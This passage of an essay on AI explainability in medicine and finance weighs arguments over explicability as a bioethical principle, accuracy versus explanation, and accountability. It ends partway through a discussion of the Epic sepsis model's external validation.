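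Adams needs to show only that a middle-level norm can count as a principle within this tradition, not that the early version was better. He thinks explicability qualifies. He argues that, on any plausible moral theory, professionals must understand what they are working with if they are to be responsible for the harm it does, and that using a tool they know they can't understand is reckless. Explicability is also specific enough to guide what developers and doctors do about AI.

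Adams's precedent is the "mutuality principle", which DeMarco (2005), in *Principlism and moral dilemmas*, proposed adding to the original four principles. It requires people to make basic moral values support one another. Suppose a nurse alone on a night shift has to choose between two patients who both need her. Under the mutuality principle, the hospital should try to prevent such conflicts, perhaps by employing a second nurse. Regret or an apology to the other patient isn't enough. DeMarco argues that this principle can't be derived from the other four because it is about them. Adams says that explicability is similarly about the other four, since it creates the conditions in which people can apply and fulfil them.

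On this view, it doesn't matter that explicability ranks below the others. Principlists already rank principles. For example, Gillon, a leading British advocate of the approach, calls autonomy "first among equals".

Adams shows that the first premise is optional, but his analogy with mutuality has a weakness. DeMarco's principle of mutuality fills a gap, because none of the four principles covers what to do when they conflict. It is harder to find a gap that explicability fills. If a doctor must not harm her patients, she already has a duty to find out whether her tools harm them.

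The middle level may also admit too many principles. Every plausible moral theory implies that surgeons should wash their hands, and the rule connects those theories with practice, yet few people would count hygiene as a principle alongside beneficence and justice. Adams could reply that explicability is more general than hygiene because it bears on all four principles, but competence and honest record-keeping also bear on all four.

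### One duty or several

Loi and colleagues (2020), who compared twenty ethics codes on AI and big data, propose replacing explicability with three principles: control, transparency and accountability. Added to the original four, these would make seven. The bank's loan rule and the hospital's cancer network support dividing explicability in some way, because a single score would hide that the loan rule lacks accountability while the cancer network lacks intelligibility. The disadvantage is a longer list of principles, which Floridi and Cowls had set out to avoid.

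Cheon proposes treating explicability as a prima facie duty, which holds unless something more important outweighs it. For example, one may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to drive an injured neighbour to hospital. Gillon describes the original four principles as prima facie commitments too, so explicability would bind people in the same way.

Cheon limits the duty to morally significant uses, in which an algorithm assesses a person and the result affects her life. Developers have the duty most directly, because only they can make an algorithm explicable. Organisations that commission algorithms have to demand explicable ones, and regulators have to make sure the organisations get them. Explanations should go to the people who make decisions with the system, so that they can decide for themselves whether to follow an output, and to the people the decisions are about, so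 that they can know whether their trust is justified.

Several considerations can outweigh the duty. In medical diagnosis, greater accuracy may justify using an opaque system. In an emergency, there may be no time to generate an explanation. A detailed account of why an employer rejected a job applicant could reveal private information. Cheon adds that such trade-offs are legitimate only if the people affected accept them. This condition is demanding because some people, such as patients who arrive unconscious, are unable to accept a trade-off.

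Like the reductionists, Cheon thinks explicability is valuable because it serves more fundamental values, which he takes to be autonomy and trustworthiness. His view shows that a duty can derive from deeper values and still have its own force in everyday decisions. For example, people keep promises without working out each time what good it will do.

### Robbins's three objections

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to any principle that requires AI to be explicable, whether or not it derives from other principles. He argues that the need for an explanation belongs to decisions that can cause harm, not to whoever or whatever makes them. For example, he demands an explanation if his daughter hits her brother, but if she suddenly starts dancing, he doesn't mind when she shrugs and says she doesn't know why. It would be absurd to require children to be explicable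 in general. Once we have listed the decisions that can cause harm, the principle no longer has anything to do with AI.

This argument is right about where the need for explanation comes from. Floridi and colleagues largely accept it, since they recommend explanations for "socially significant" decisions. But a duty to explain certain decisions limits the tools people may use to make them, and Robbins himself concludes that opaque machine learning should not make them. There is also a reason to examine the decider. Unlike a child who hits her brother once, a network that underestimates the risk to asthmatic patients repeats the error in every hospital that uses it. Each decision might look reasonable to the doctor who sees it, so only someone who examined the whole system would see the fault.

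Robbins next objects that a general requirement would rule out useful and harmless systems. Nobody needs to know why a program chose a move in the board game Go. He also describes a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that if the program misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it.

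That last claim is too optimistic, as Robbins partly admits in a footnote. An operator who gets used to the program may stop listening for signs that it misses, and the experiments on overreliance suggest that this happens. The program could still save many lives, but it isn't harmless in the way a Go program is. Robbins gives another example with a similar problem, a program for detecting cancerous moles that outperformed dermatologists but did poorly on dark skin. He regards this as a performance problem unrelated to explanation. A hospital could discover it by counting errors, but only if someone thought to count them separately by skin colour.

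### Whether explicable machine learning is redundant

Robbins's third objection is the most ambitious, because it applies even when the stakes are high. He presents it as a catch-22:

1. An explanation gives a person control over a decision only if she knows which considerations are acceptable.
2. If she knows which considerations are acceptable, a programmer can write them into an ordinary program.
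3. If a programmer can do that, nobody needs machine learning for the decision.

So explicable machine learning is either useless or unnecessary. Suppose a system refuses a loan because the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A bank employee can reject this explanation only because she knows that height and race are irrelevant. But Robbins thinks that if she knows which facts are relevant, such as debts and savings, the bank should program a rule that uses them instead of using machine learning.

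The second step fails for at least two reasons. One is that a list of acceptable considerations doesn't determine how much each should count. Under the bank's rule, 0.4 × income − 0.6 × debt, the applicant scored 7 and needed 10. If the bank swapped the two weights, she would score 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 15 = 18 and get the loan. Both rules use only income and debt, and a banker who approves of both considerations may have no idea which rule better predicts who will repay. Machine learning can find the weights from past loans.

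People can also recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones, as Buijsman (2023) replies to Robbins in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* Most people can tell whether someone has correctly identified a cat, and on what basis, but nobody has managed to write down rules that pick out all and only cats. The same goes for judging whether someone drives well. Researchers turned to machine learning because such abilities are hard to put into rules.

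The pneumonia project is a counterexample because both the explanation and the machine learning were useful. The researchers knew enough to reject the asthma pattern but not enough to set all the other weights themselves, so they still needed logistic regression to learn them.

The same argument applies to opaque networks, which Robbins could say are his target, rather than an old and readable method like logistic regression. A radiologist who learns that a network diagnoses pneumonia from bone density can reject its reasoning, although she could never write a program that reads X-rays. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that clinicians often fail to draw this conclusion from a heat map. That is a problem with the explanations or with how people use them, and it doesn't make machine learning redundant.

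Part of the dilemma remains, because sometimes nobody knows whether the consideration given in an explanation is good or bad. Robbins imagines a diagnostic system that relies on a very specific eye colour. A doctor can't tell from this explanation whether to accept the diagnosis. Researchers would have to test whether eye colour indicates the disease, and the patient may need treatment long before they finish. Such an explanation contributes to research but gives the doctor little control over the decision in front of her. The doctors in the sepsis study who thought the listed facts made no physiological sense were in roughly this position.

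Robbins also thinks explanations should go to the person using the system, because a loan applicant can't judge whether her debt-to-income ratio justified a refusal. Cheon replies that the applicant may need background knowledge as well as an explanation, but that this doesn't make the explanation unnecessary. The applicant also needs no expertise to notice that the bank has the wrong figure for her debts.

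### A system that wrongs nobody

We can test whether explicability has an end of its own by imagining a case that satisfies the other four principles. Suppose a hospital uses an opaque network to assign patients recovering from hip surgery to one of two exercise programmes. No patient does worse than she would have if a physiotherapist had chosen, and most do better. Men and women, rich and poor, benefit equally. The hospital tells every patient that nobody can explain the assignments and offers to have a physiotherapist choose instead, and every patient freely picks the network.

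Other principles, such as justice and autonomy, easily pass this kind of test. If the network helped men recover faster but left women no better off, it would be unfair even though it harmed nobody. If the hospital used the network without asking its patients, it would wrong them even if they all recovered quickly. Each principle therefore matters apart from the others.

The case that opacity is wrong in itself is weaker. A patient who asks why she is in the second programme will hear that nobody knows, which may disappoint her, but she accepted this in advance and had an alternative. Many readers will still feel uneasy, perhaps because they suspect that the network harms some patients whom nobody has thought to check, or that it will go wrong next year. These are worries about harm, and the example rules them out. Real hospitals can't simply assume that there is no such harm, so they need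 explanations or some other evidence.

Now suppose the hospital also answers to nobody for the network. It can change the network whenever it likes, and no patient, board or regulator can demand a reason. So far it has done nothing wrong. A tenant whose landlord could evict him at any moment has a reasonable complaint even if the landlord never does, and the patients seem to have a similar one. They agreed to an unexplained assignment, which is different from agreeing that the hospital never has to justify itself.

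The four principles can accommodate this complaint only if justice means more than the fair distribution of treatment and other resources. Ursin and colleagues read justice more broadly, to include a right to justification. Someone who prefers the narrower reading has a reason to add a principle of accountability, close to one of the three principles that Loi and colleagues suggest. The thought experiment gives no similar reason to add a principle of intelligibility.

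### What depends on the number of principles

People who disagree about whether explicability is a fifth principle often ask for the same things in practice. *AI ethics for the everyday intensivist* (2025) calls for a fifth principle because, without explicability, doctors can't assess an AI system against the other four. Reductionists give the same reason for leaving it off the list. Ursin and Timmermann argued that no fifth principle was necessary, but two years later they and others distinguished four levels of explicability that informed consent requires and showed how developers could meet them, in *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence* (Ursin, Lindner and colleagues, 2023).

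Listing explicability as a separate principle may help people remember to ask for explanations. A hospital committee that works through a list of principles will discuss explanations if they are on the list, but may forget to if it has to derive the need for them from non-maleficence. Ursin and colleagues concede that naming explicability is useful for this sort of reason, though they don't think it has to be a principle.

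The number of principles could also affect who has to make the case when evidence is missing. According to Cortese and colleagues, nobody should reject an algorithm for being unexplainable unless the objection rests on one of the four principles. On Cheon's view, a hospital that wants to use an opaque system for a significant decision must first give a good reason. If nobody has tested the system thoroughly, the first rule favours the hospital and the second its critics. But a reductionist could also adopt Cheon's rule as a precaution against harm, without counting explicability as a principle.

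The most serious consequence would be counting the same benefit twice. Suppose a hospital must choose between two programs for detecting cancer. With the opaque one, its radiologists find 90 of every 100 tumours. The readable one is less accurate, but it helps the radiologists notice its mistakes, and together they find 89. Assume that the programs are equally fair and that patients would consent to either. The 89 already includes everything that readability does to prevent harm. If explicability also has weight of its own, the hospital could choose the readable program and miss one more tumour in every hundred, which would be hard to justify to the patient whose tumour it missed.

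Floridi and Adams need not accept that choice, because they value explicability for what it does for the other principles. Cheon allows greater accuracy to outweigh explicability. Only someone who thinks understanding matters even when it benefits nobody would have to choose the readable program, and none of these defenders of explicability holds that view.

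## Whether an accurate system may be used without an explanation

The hospital that had to choose between two cancer programs knew how many tumours its radiologists would find with each. Many hospitals know less, perhaps only that an opaque program outperformed doctors on a set of old scans. Some philosophers think strong enough evidence of accuracy can justify using such a program even if nobody can explain its outputs. Others think institutions owe people reasons for important decisions, however good the results are.

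### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that people who demand explanations from AI are asking for something medicine often can't provide. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century, and nobody is certain why it works. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) makes the same point about paracetamol, arguing that people trust it because of the trials, regulators and doctors behind it.

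London adds that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. They could have explained the operation clearly to every patient, but trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concludes that where doctors know little about the underlying causes, they shouldn't give up accuracy for the sake of explanations. Doing so harms patients "whose diseases go undiagnosed", in a passage that Buijsman quotes in *Accuracy is not all you need!*

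London thinks the pneumonia network supports his view, even though it looks like a counterexample. The network correctly predicted who would die under the hospitals' usual care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who could do without that care. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks for which tests have shown it works, much as they approve a drug for particular diseases. Hospitals should also compare the system with usual care in trials before adopting it, and keep checking it afterwards.

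This answers the objection, but a trial in which the network decided on admissions could have revealed the danger to asthmatic patients only by sending some of them home. The researchers discovered it from a readable rule, using old records, without putting anyone at risk.

The comparison with drugs also has limits. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin always works in the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. How aspirin works is also a fact of nature, but people decide how algorithms work, so a hospital can ask a developer for a program that is easier to understand.

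### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ground the argument from accuracy in the theory of knowledge. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary system called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, doctors are justified in believing that the dose it recommends is right, even if they don't know how it calculated that dose.

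More formally, if $T$ means that the next set of results is trustworthy, then

$P(T \mid \text{reliable process}) > P(T \mid \text{luck})$

Being better than luck is a low bar for chemotherapy, so a lot depends on the evidence that the process is reliable. Durán and Jongsma accept four kinds:

- tests against known solutions and experimental data
- checks that the results don't merely reflect some quirk of the model
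- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

The last kind excludes some systems that do well on tests. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might score well on a dataset, but experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation methods could replace this evidence. If a second program explains the first, a doctor has to trust the second program too, and it may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to separate explanation methods, but not to a model simple enough for the doctor to read. Véliz and colleagues also notice an inconsistency. Durán and Jongsma say their theory doesn't require transparency, but elsewhere they call transparency necessary to establish that an algorithm is reliable.

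A further difficulty is that reliability depends on which cases one counts. Suppose dose-AI gets the dose right for 99% of patients with healthy kidneys but only 50% of patients with kidney disease, who make up 2% of the total. Its overall accuracy is

$0.98 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.50 \approx 98\%$

A doctor who knows only this figure has good reason to trust the next dose, unless she can see that the patient has kidney disease. Testing the system separately on such patients would have revealed the problem. Without those tests, she could still have learned of it from an explanation showing that the dose didn't depend on kidney function.

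An accurate system can also become less accurate over time. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that has correctly learned to treat living near a toxic factory as a sign of serious cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may keep sending people from the area for unnecessary operations. Doctors would find this hard to notice, because a patient who never needed surgery looks much like one cured by surgery.

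Durán and Jongsma themselves don't think reliability alone justifies acting on an output. Suppose a reliable system detects that a premature baby is at high risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop sepsis. Both groups are trying to put safety first, and the system's accuracy doesn't determine which group is right.

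An opaque system may already have made part of the patient's choice of treatment. Véliz and colleagues worry that a recommendation for chemotherapy could contain hidden assumptions about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life. Durán and Jongsma suggest that systems should rank several treatments and list their risks, so that the patient can choose. That would help if the patient knew what the ranking measured. A list ranked by expected survival would mislead someone who mainly wanted to avoid pain, unless her doctor told her how to read it, which the doctor could do without understanding the calculation.

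### Other ways to get what explanations promise

Maya Krishnan, another critic of the demand for explanations, thinks people usually want them as a means to other goals. In a 2020 paper, she considers three such goals and argues that each can be achieved without making a model interpretable.

Her first goal is justification. Like Durán and Jongsma, she thinks reliability can justify believing an output, but she denies that a causal account of a network would. In a summary of *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri (2021) quotes her comparison with someone who, when asked for the reasons behind an answer, describes "how their neurons are firing". Such a description could be complete and true and still give no reason to accept the answer.

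The second goal is preventing discrimination. Krishnan points out that a bank can compare how its system treats different groups and correct any bias it finds, without understanding the model. This works best for large groups that the bank already records. Eight yes-or-no characteristics, such as being over 60 or having a disability, produce $2^8 = 256$ combinations. A bank with 10,000 applicants would average 39 people in each, which is often too few to distinguish bias from chance. An applicant also can't learn from group statistics whether bias affected her own result.

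The third goal is reconciling human judgement with the machine's. Suppose a system is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%. If those figures are all she knows, she should follow the system whenever they disagree. To do better than the system, she has to recognise the cases in which she is more likely to be right. Krishnan thinks it is enough to know which features the system used, and sometimes it is. If the patient is taking a drug that isn't in the record, the doctor knows that the system didn't take it into account. But if the drug was in the record, she would need to know how it affected the system's answer. Buijsman objects that lists of important features, which are supposed to tell doctors this, have done little to improve decisions in experiments.

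### Explanations that rationalise

Some critics think the available explanations are worse than none. Babic and Cohen argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that the law shouldn't require explanations produced after the fact by a separate method. In their view, these explanations often fail to guide people's actions, reveal the actual reasons for a decision, or support judgements such as blame. They call the methods "insincere-by-design" and their results "fool's gold".

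The method they have in mind approximates the original model with a simpler one near a particular case, as LIME does. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic and colleagues give the example of a man named Steve whose loan application has failed. Suppose the bank's opaque model works out his score from his income $x$, in thousands of pounds, in this way:

$s(x) = 20 - \dfrac{(50-x)^2}{100}$

Steve earns £20,000 and scores 11, but he needs 16. At his income, the slope of the curve is 0.6 points per £1,000, so a straight-line approximation implies that he needs to earn about £8,300 more. But if he finds a job that pays that much more and applies again, he will score only 15.3, because the curve flattens as income rises. He actually needs to earn £10,000 more than he does now. For an applicant who earns £40,000, the slope is 0.2, so the method would make income seem a third as important as it did for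 Steve.

A counterfactual explanation calculated from the bank's own model would have given Steve the correct figure. He could rely on it only if the bank kept the same model and threshold, but it wouldn't be a rationalisation. Babic and Cohen's criticism is therefore strongest against approximations. They prefer interpretable models and accept that these will sometimes be less accurate.

Babic, Savulescu and colleagues later proposed a different goal for systems that are too complex to interpret. They distinguish motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. Explanation methods are meant to reveal motivating reasons but can't, so they think society should ask for normative reasons instead. For example, a hospital that uses an algorithm to allocate donated organs should be able to defend the resulting distribution of benefits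 and harms. If the system is reliable and the hospital can justify using it, people can trust it without an explanation.

Babic and colleagues argue that understanding doesn't guarantee trust. They imagine a transparent algorithm for allocating organs that is fair except that it lowers a patient's chances of receiving one by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood it would trust it less. They are right, but the example is also a good argument for understanding. If the algorithm were opaque, these drivers' chances would be reduced just as much, and probably nobody would think to check whether the colour of a patient's car mattered.

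Robbins (2025) argues in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that explanations from separate methods are unlikely to have any ethical value. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can order a biopsy, a laboratory test of a tissue sample. Once she has the result, it no longer matters why the program suspected cancer. But no test can confirm that a program has picked the best candidate for a job, since reasonable people disagree about what makes a good candidate. In such cases, people need to evaluate the considerations themselves. Robbins compares using an explanation method to asking outsiders to guess a hiring committee's reasons without speaking to the committee.

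He accepts that explanations can be useful for research. If a program detects skin cancer from some unexpected feature, scientists can investigate that feature even if the explanation is only roughly right.

The biopsy argument does not cover patients who never have a biopsy. Suppose a program examines 1,000 moles, 20 of them cancerous, and flags 60, including 18 of the cancerous ones. Biopsies will clear the 42 false alarms, but the other two patients with cancer will go home untested because the program did not flag their moles. Doctors could check the negative results too, but they usually won't, even though a missed cancer is more dangerous than a false alarm.

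Robbins also argues, too pessimistically, that nobody can judge an explanation without already understanding the model, just as nobody can judge a translation from German without knowing German. If the explanation is that income decided the result, anyone who can run the model can change the income and see whether the result changes. Such tests can expose false explanations, though they can't prove that an explanation is complete.

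Robbins criticizes explanations, but unlike London, he recommends avoiding opaque models altogether where people need to evaluate the considerations behind a decision. He and London could therefore agree about a program that flags moles for biopsy but disagree about one that ranks job applicants.

### What institutions owe people besides good results

The arguments from accuracy treat an explanation as a means to better decisions. In a 2022 paper that Buijsman discusses, Kate Vredenburgh instead bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, people's ability to represent their own interests. People need to know the rules to plan their lives, and they need to be able to remedy mistakes and unfair treatment afterwards. On this view, a loan applicant's ability to influence what happens to her matters even if she would have received the same result without it.

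Seth Lazar argues that automated decisions give some people more power over others, and that such power must be legitimate even when its holders use it well. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, describes Lazar's publicity requirement, which says that those who authorise the power must be able to find out whether its holders are using it legitimately and with proper authority. A welfare agency could pay everyone the right amount and still fail this requirement if citizens had no way to tell what its system was doing.

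Chan (2023) argues that to respect their patients' dignity and autonomy, doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or recommended treatment. A patient who hears only that a reliable system recommends surgery can agree or refuse, but she can't discuss whether the reasons for the recommendation apply to her.

Facts about the whole system can meet many of these demands. During the COVID-19 pandemic, automated calculations replaced final exams for many UK school students. Taylor describes the outcry that followed when students from weaker schools received lower grades because the calculations took each school's expected performance into account. A student could object to the system if she knew only that it worked this way. But if she thought she deserved a higher grade than her classmates, she also needed to know what assumptions about her went into the calculation.

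Buijsman cites Ploug and Holm, who list four things a patient might contest about an AI system's diagnosis: the data, possible bias, the system's performance, and its role in the decision. A hospital could answer her by showing her the record the system used and publishing test results, even if it couldn't explain any of the system's outputs. Buijsman thinks this leaves out objections to the reasoning. A patient may accept all the facts and still reject the reasoning, but she can't do that until someone tells her what it was.

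| Argument | What facts about the system can show | What only reasons for the single decision can show |
|---|---|---|
| Self-advocacy beforehand | Which facts count and what the system is for | Nothing yet, since there is no decision |
| Self-advocacy afterwards | Whether the system is biased or often wrong | Whether the reasoning was sound in this person's case |
| Legitimate power | Who authorised the system, for what purpose and with what results | Whether officials stayed within their authority in a disputed case |
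| Respect for patients | How reliable the system is and what part it plays | Why this diagnosis or treatment suits this patient |

Taylor warns that a good case for explanations doesn't establish a right to them. Following Vredenburgh, she thinks the case must be strong enough to justify the burden of providing them, and for opaque systems this may be impossible. She recommends judging such systems by their outcomes. This works better for complaints that whole groups were treated unfairly, like the one about the grades, than for complaints about single cases. An audit could find that a bank's system was fair overall without helping an applicant whose case it had misjudged.

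Chan's argument seems to require the most explanation, but it calls for an explanation of the diagnosis or the treatment, which a doctor can often give without referring to the AI. If a biopsy has found cancer cells, she can tell the patient so, even if she ordered the biopsy because of the AI's output. She needs an explanation of that output only if it is her reason for the diagnosis.

### Whether doctors are opaque too

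Defenders of opaque AI often reply that doctors can't explain their own decisions very well either. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often decide on the basis of intuition and hunches they can't put into words. Durán and Jongsma cite them against the assumptions that human decisions are easy to inspect and that AI should have to be more transparent than people. Adams, in his defence of explicability as a fifth principle, turns the objection into a syllogism, which runs roughly as follows:

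1. If explicability is a principle, medicine must not rely on decisions that are unintelligible and unaccountable.
2. Doctors regularly make such decisions.
3. Therefore, if explicability is a principle, doctors regularly violate it.

Anyone who accepts the conclusion has to condemn much of ordinary medicine. Applying the principle only to machines would avoid the conclusion, but that seems to be a double standard.

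Günther and Kasirzadeh reject the first premise by defending the double standard, arguing that automated systems should be more transparent than people. One reason for this is scale. A doctor with a mistaken hunch endangers only her own patients, and her colleagues may notice, but a network repeats its mistake in every hospital that uses it.

Peters disputes the second premise. A doctor may be unable to say what led her to a decision, but she learned her habits during training in which people gave reasons for them and others approved or corrected them. Her hunches can therefore be rational even when she can't explain them. Adams builds on this and thinks it doesn't matter that a doctor can't state her reasons if other people can find them in the norms and practices around her. Nobody can explain a network's output this way, because its weights didn't come from that kind of training.

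This reply explains typical decisions better than bad ones. We can use medical norms to explain why a doctor gave antibiotics for pneumonia, but not why she underestimated one patient's pain, and people are most likely to want an explanation in cases like the second. The contrast with AI isn't complete either, because the explanation for the asthma pattern was a hospital practice, which the researchers could investigate without reading the network's weights.

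The second premise has a simpler weakness. It assumes that doctors are unaccountable. A hospital board can question a doctor, and a court can order her to pay compensation, however well she understands her own mind. So even if doctors were as unintelligible as neural networks, someone would usually be accountable for their decisions. A hospital that wants to use AI without an explanation, as it does with doctors, would have to provide the same accountability.

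Buijsman adds that other people can evaluate a doctor's explanation even if it isn't an accurate account of her thoughts. If she says she diagnosed pneumonia because of a fever and a shadow on the X-ray, a colleague can check the patient's temperature and X-ray and judge whether they support the diagnosis. Babic and colleagues make a similar comparison with US appeal judges, who ask whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to discover her true motives.

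### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman starts from London's own concern, better results for patients. A system's accuracy doesn't determine those results, because in important matters a person usually makes the final decision. If $a$ is the share of cases the system gets right, $r$ the share of those in which the person also decides correctly, and $c$ the share of its mistakes that she corrects, then

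$\text{final accuracy} = a \times r + (1-a) \times c$

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and its users decide correctly in 98% of those cases and correct half of its mistakes, so their overall accuracy is 93.2%. If a system that is right 94% of the time makes them less attentive, so that they correct only a tenth of its mistakes, their accuracy falls to 92.7%. The finding that the recruiters did worse with a more accurate AI suggests that this can happen. Grote also thinks that opacity matters partly because it could worsen the decisions doctors make with the help of machines.

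Explanations can also help institutions improve. Buijsman mentions Tesla cars that slowed down on the motorway because their software classified the full moon as an orange traffic light. Engineers could guess the cause from the moon's colour and shape, but subtler faults are harder to diagnose from the mistakes alone. He admits that even a good diagnosis might not lead to a precise repair, since developers often have to retrain the system on different data.

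These arguments count against relying on accuracy figures, but less against London's position, because he wants trials that measure what happens to patients. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, its outcomes give no reason to reject it. The arguments from self-advocacy, legitimacy and respect would still apply.

His proposal is meant to satisfy both sides. People must be able to explain the decision, but the system can stay opaque if the explanation doesn't need to mention it. This gives hospitals and companies a strong reason to avoid systems whose output is almost the same as the final decision, and to use AI at other points in the process. In his example, a system suggests possible diagnoses and further tests for a patient with suspected sepsis. The doctor then decides based on the tests, which she understands.

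In another example, a health insurer's AI approves claims with high scores, and the company checks some of these approvals to make sure the system stays accurate. An employee examines all the other claims without help from the AI, so anyone whose claim fails can hear the reasons from the person who rejected it.

### A scan that AI reads and a scan it flags

Suppose a program reads chest scans for signs of cancer, and a radiologist signs its reports without looking closely at the images. When the program reports a tumour, she orders a biopsy, whose result will explain the diagnosis, but when it reports nothing, the patient goes home. If a tumour turns up a year later and he asks why nobody found it, the radiologist can say only that the program gave the scan a low score. Buijsman's proposal counts against this arrangement because for most patients the program's output becomes the decision.

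London could accept the arrangement if trials showed that it saved more lives than the alternatives. The two views conflict most sharply in places without enough radiologists, where patients may have to choose between an unexplained reading and none.

Buijsman prefers a procedure that Dembrower and colleagues tested in Sweden and reported in 2023. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the study, one radiologist and an AI system read it independently, and if either suspected cancer, the woman went for further tests. The new procedure found more cancers and took less work. A radiologist still looked at every woman's images and could say what he or she had seen.

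A short calculation shows why a second look helps and what it costs. Suppose the radiologist and the AI each find 80% of cancers and each wrongly flag 5% of healthy women. If their mistakes were independent, together they would find

$1 - (1-0.8)(1-0.8) = 96\%$

of the cancers, but they would also flag $1 - (1-0.05)(1-0.05) \approx 10\%$ of healthy women. Real gains will probably be smaller, because a faint tumour is hard for both to see.

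The procedure is still open to some objections. If the radiologist sees the AI's result before reading the scan, she may look for reasons to agree with it. She could then give a good explanation of a decision she would not have reached alone. In the sepsis example, the doctor can explain her diagnosis by the tests she ordered, but she may not be able to explain why the system never suggested the test that would have found the real illness. If she had stopped thinking of tests herself, she could miss the illness.

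Some decisions also have no independent evidence to explain them. A biopsy can confirm cancer, but no test can confirm today that a pneumonia patient would die next week if sent home. A hospital that followed Buijsman's proposal could use the pneumonia network to bring patients to a doctor's attention, but it shouldn't send anyone home because of a low score. The doctor would have to make that decision from her own examination.

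The most serious problem arises when the system treats people differently without making the final decision about them. Suppose the AI is bad at detecting tumours in dense breast tissue. Women with dense breasts then have one effective reader instead of the two they had before. If the radiologist misses a tumour, she can honestly explain that she saw nothing suspicious, but her explanation won't reveal that the AI gave other women a better chance of detection. Similarly, the insurer's employee can tell a man exactly why she rejected his claim, but nobody may be able to tell him why the AI paid his neighbour's identical claim without any examination.

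The hospital therefore has to look for such differences even if it can explain each decision. It could ask a second radiologist to read a random sample of the scans that nobody flagged. But if 10,000 such scans contain 20 missed cancers, a sample of 500 will contain one on average, which is far too few to compare groups of women. The hospital would learn more by tracing the women who later develop cancer, although that would be too late to catch their cancers early.

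## What clinicians and hospitals can do

One in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hundreds of hospitals therefore run a program that checks every patient's record several times an hour and alerts staff when the risk of sepsis looks high. Staff still decide on treatment, as Buijsman recommends, so a doctor who starts antibiotics can point to the patient's fever and blood tests as her reasons. But someone still has to answer for the alerts that waste her time and for the patients with sepsis whom the program never flagged.

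### Before the hospital switches it on

Accountability starts with the developer, who owes the hospital an account of the tool. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, which works with hospitals, technology companies and patient groups, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The guidance advises hospitals to ask developers how they tested the tool, how they looked for bias, and whether they will tune or check it on patients like the hospital's own. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, adds that hospitals should request model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, data and performance. For a sepsis alert, the hospital should also ask how sepsis and its start time were defined in the training data.

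Someone in the hospital needs to be responsible for the alert. The Joint Commission and its partner recommend designating someone with technical expertise to lead the use of AI, and reporting regularly to the hospital's board on how the tools are performing. The board can then question a particular person. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a review of AI for lung cancer, recommends writing down who should use a model, when they should not use it, and what score calls for action.

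The hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. The best-known sepsis alert gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and its developer suggested a threshold between five and eight. At the University of Michigan's hospital, an operations committee chose six. If a patient with a score of five turns out to have sepsis, the committee, not the nurse on duty, can explain why nobody received an alert.

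### What a test on local patients found

Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals, released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the model's was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

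Patient Safety Solutions, a newsletter, gives the two figures that matter most to a ward. The model's sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis whom it flagged, was 33%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it left alone, was 83%. About 7% of patients had sepsis, so among 1,000 patients there would be

$70 \times 0.33 \approx 23 \text{ true alerts} \qquad 930 \times 0.17 \approx 158 \text{ false alerts}$

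and the share of alerts that were right would be

$\dfrac{23}{23 + 158} \approx 13\%$

The study's own figure is 12%, because slightly under 7% of its patients had sepsis. The other 47 patients with sepsis would not set off an alert.

Many of the true alerts also gave doctors no new information. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time. So one in every 38 patients who set off an alert might have benefited from it.

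Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap between the two sets of figures to Epic's definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed more than two thirds of the sepsis cases. It wouldn't have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

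A second test at the same hospital came closer to explaining the fault. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the model three times on 77,582 stays, each time counting fewer of its predictions:

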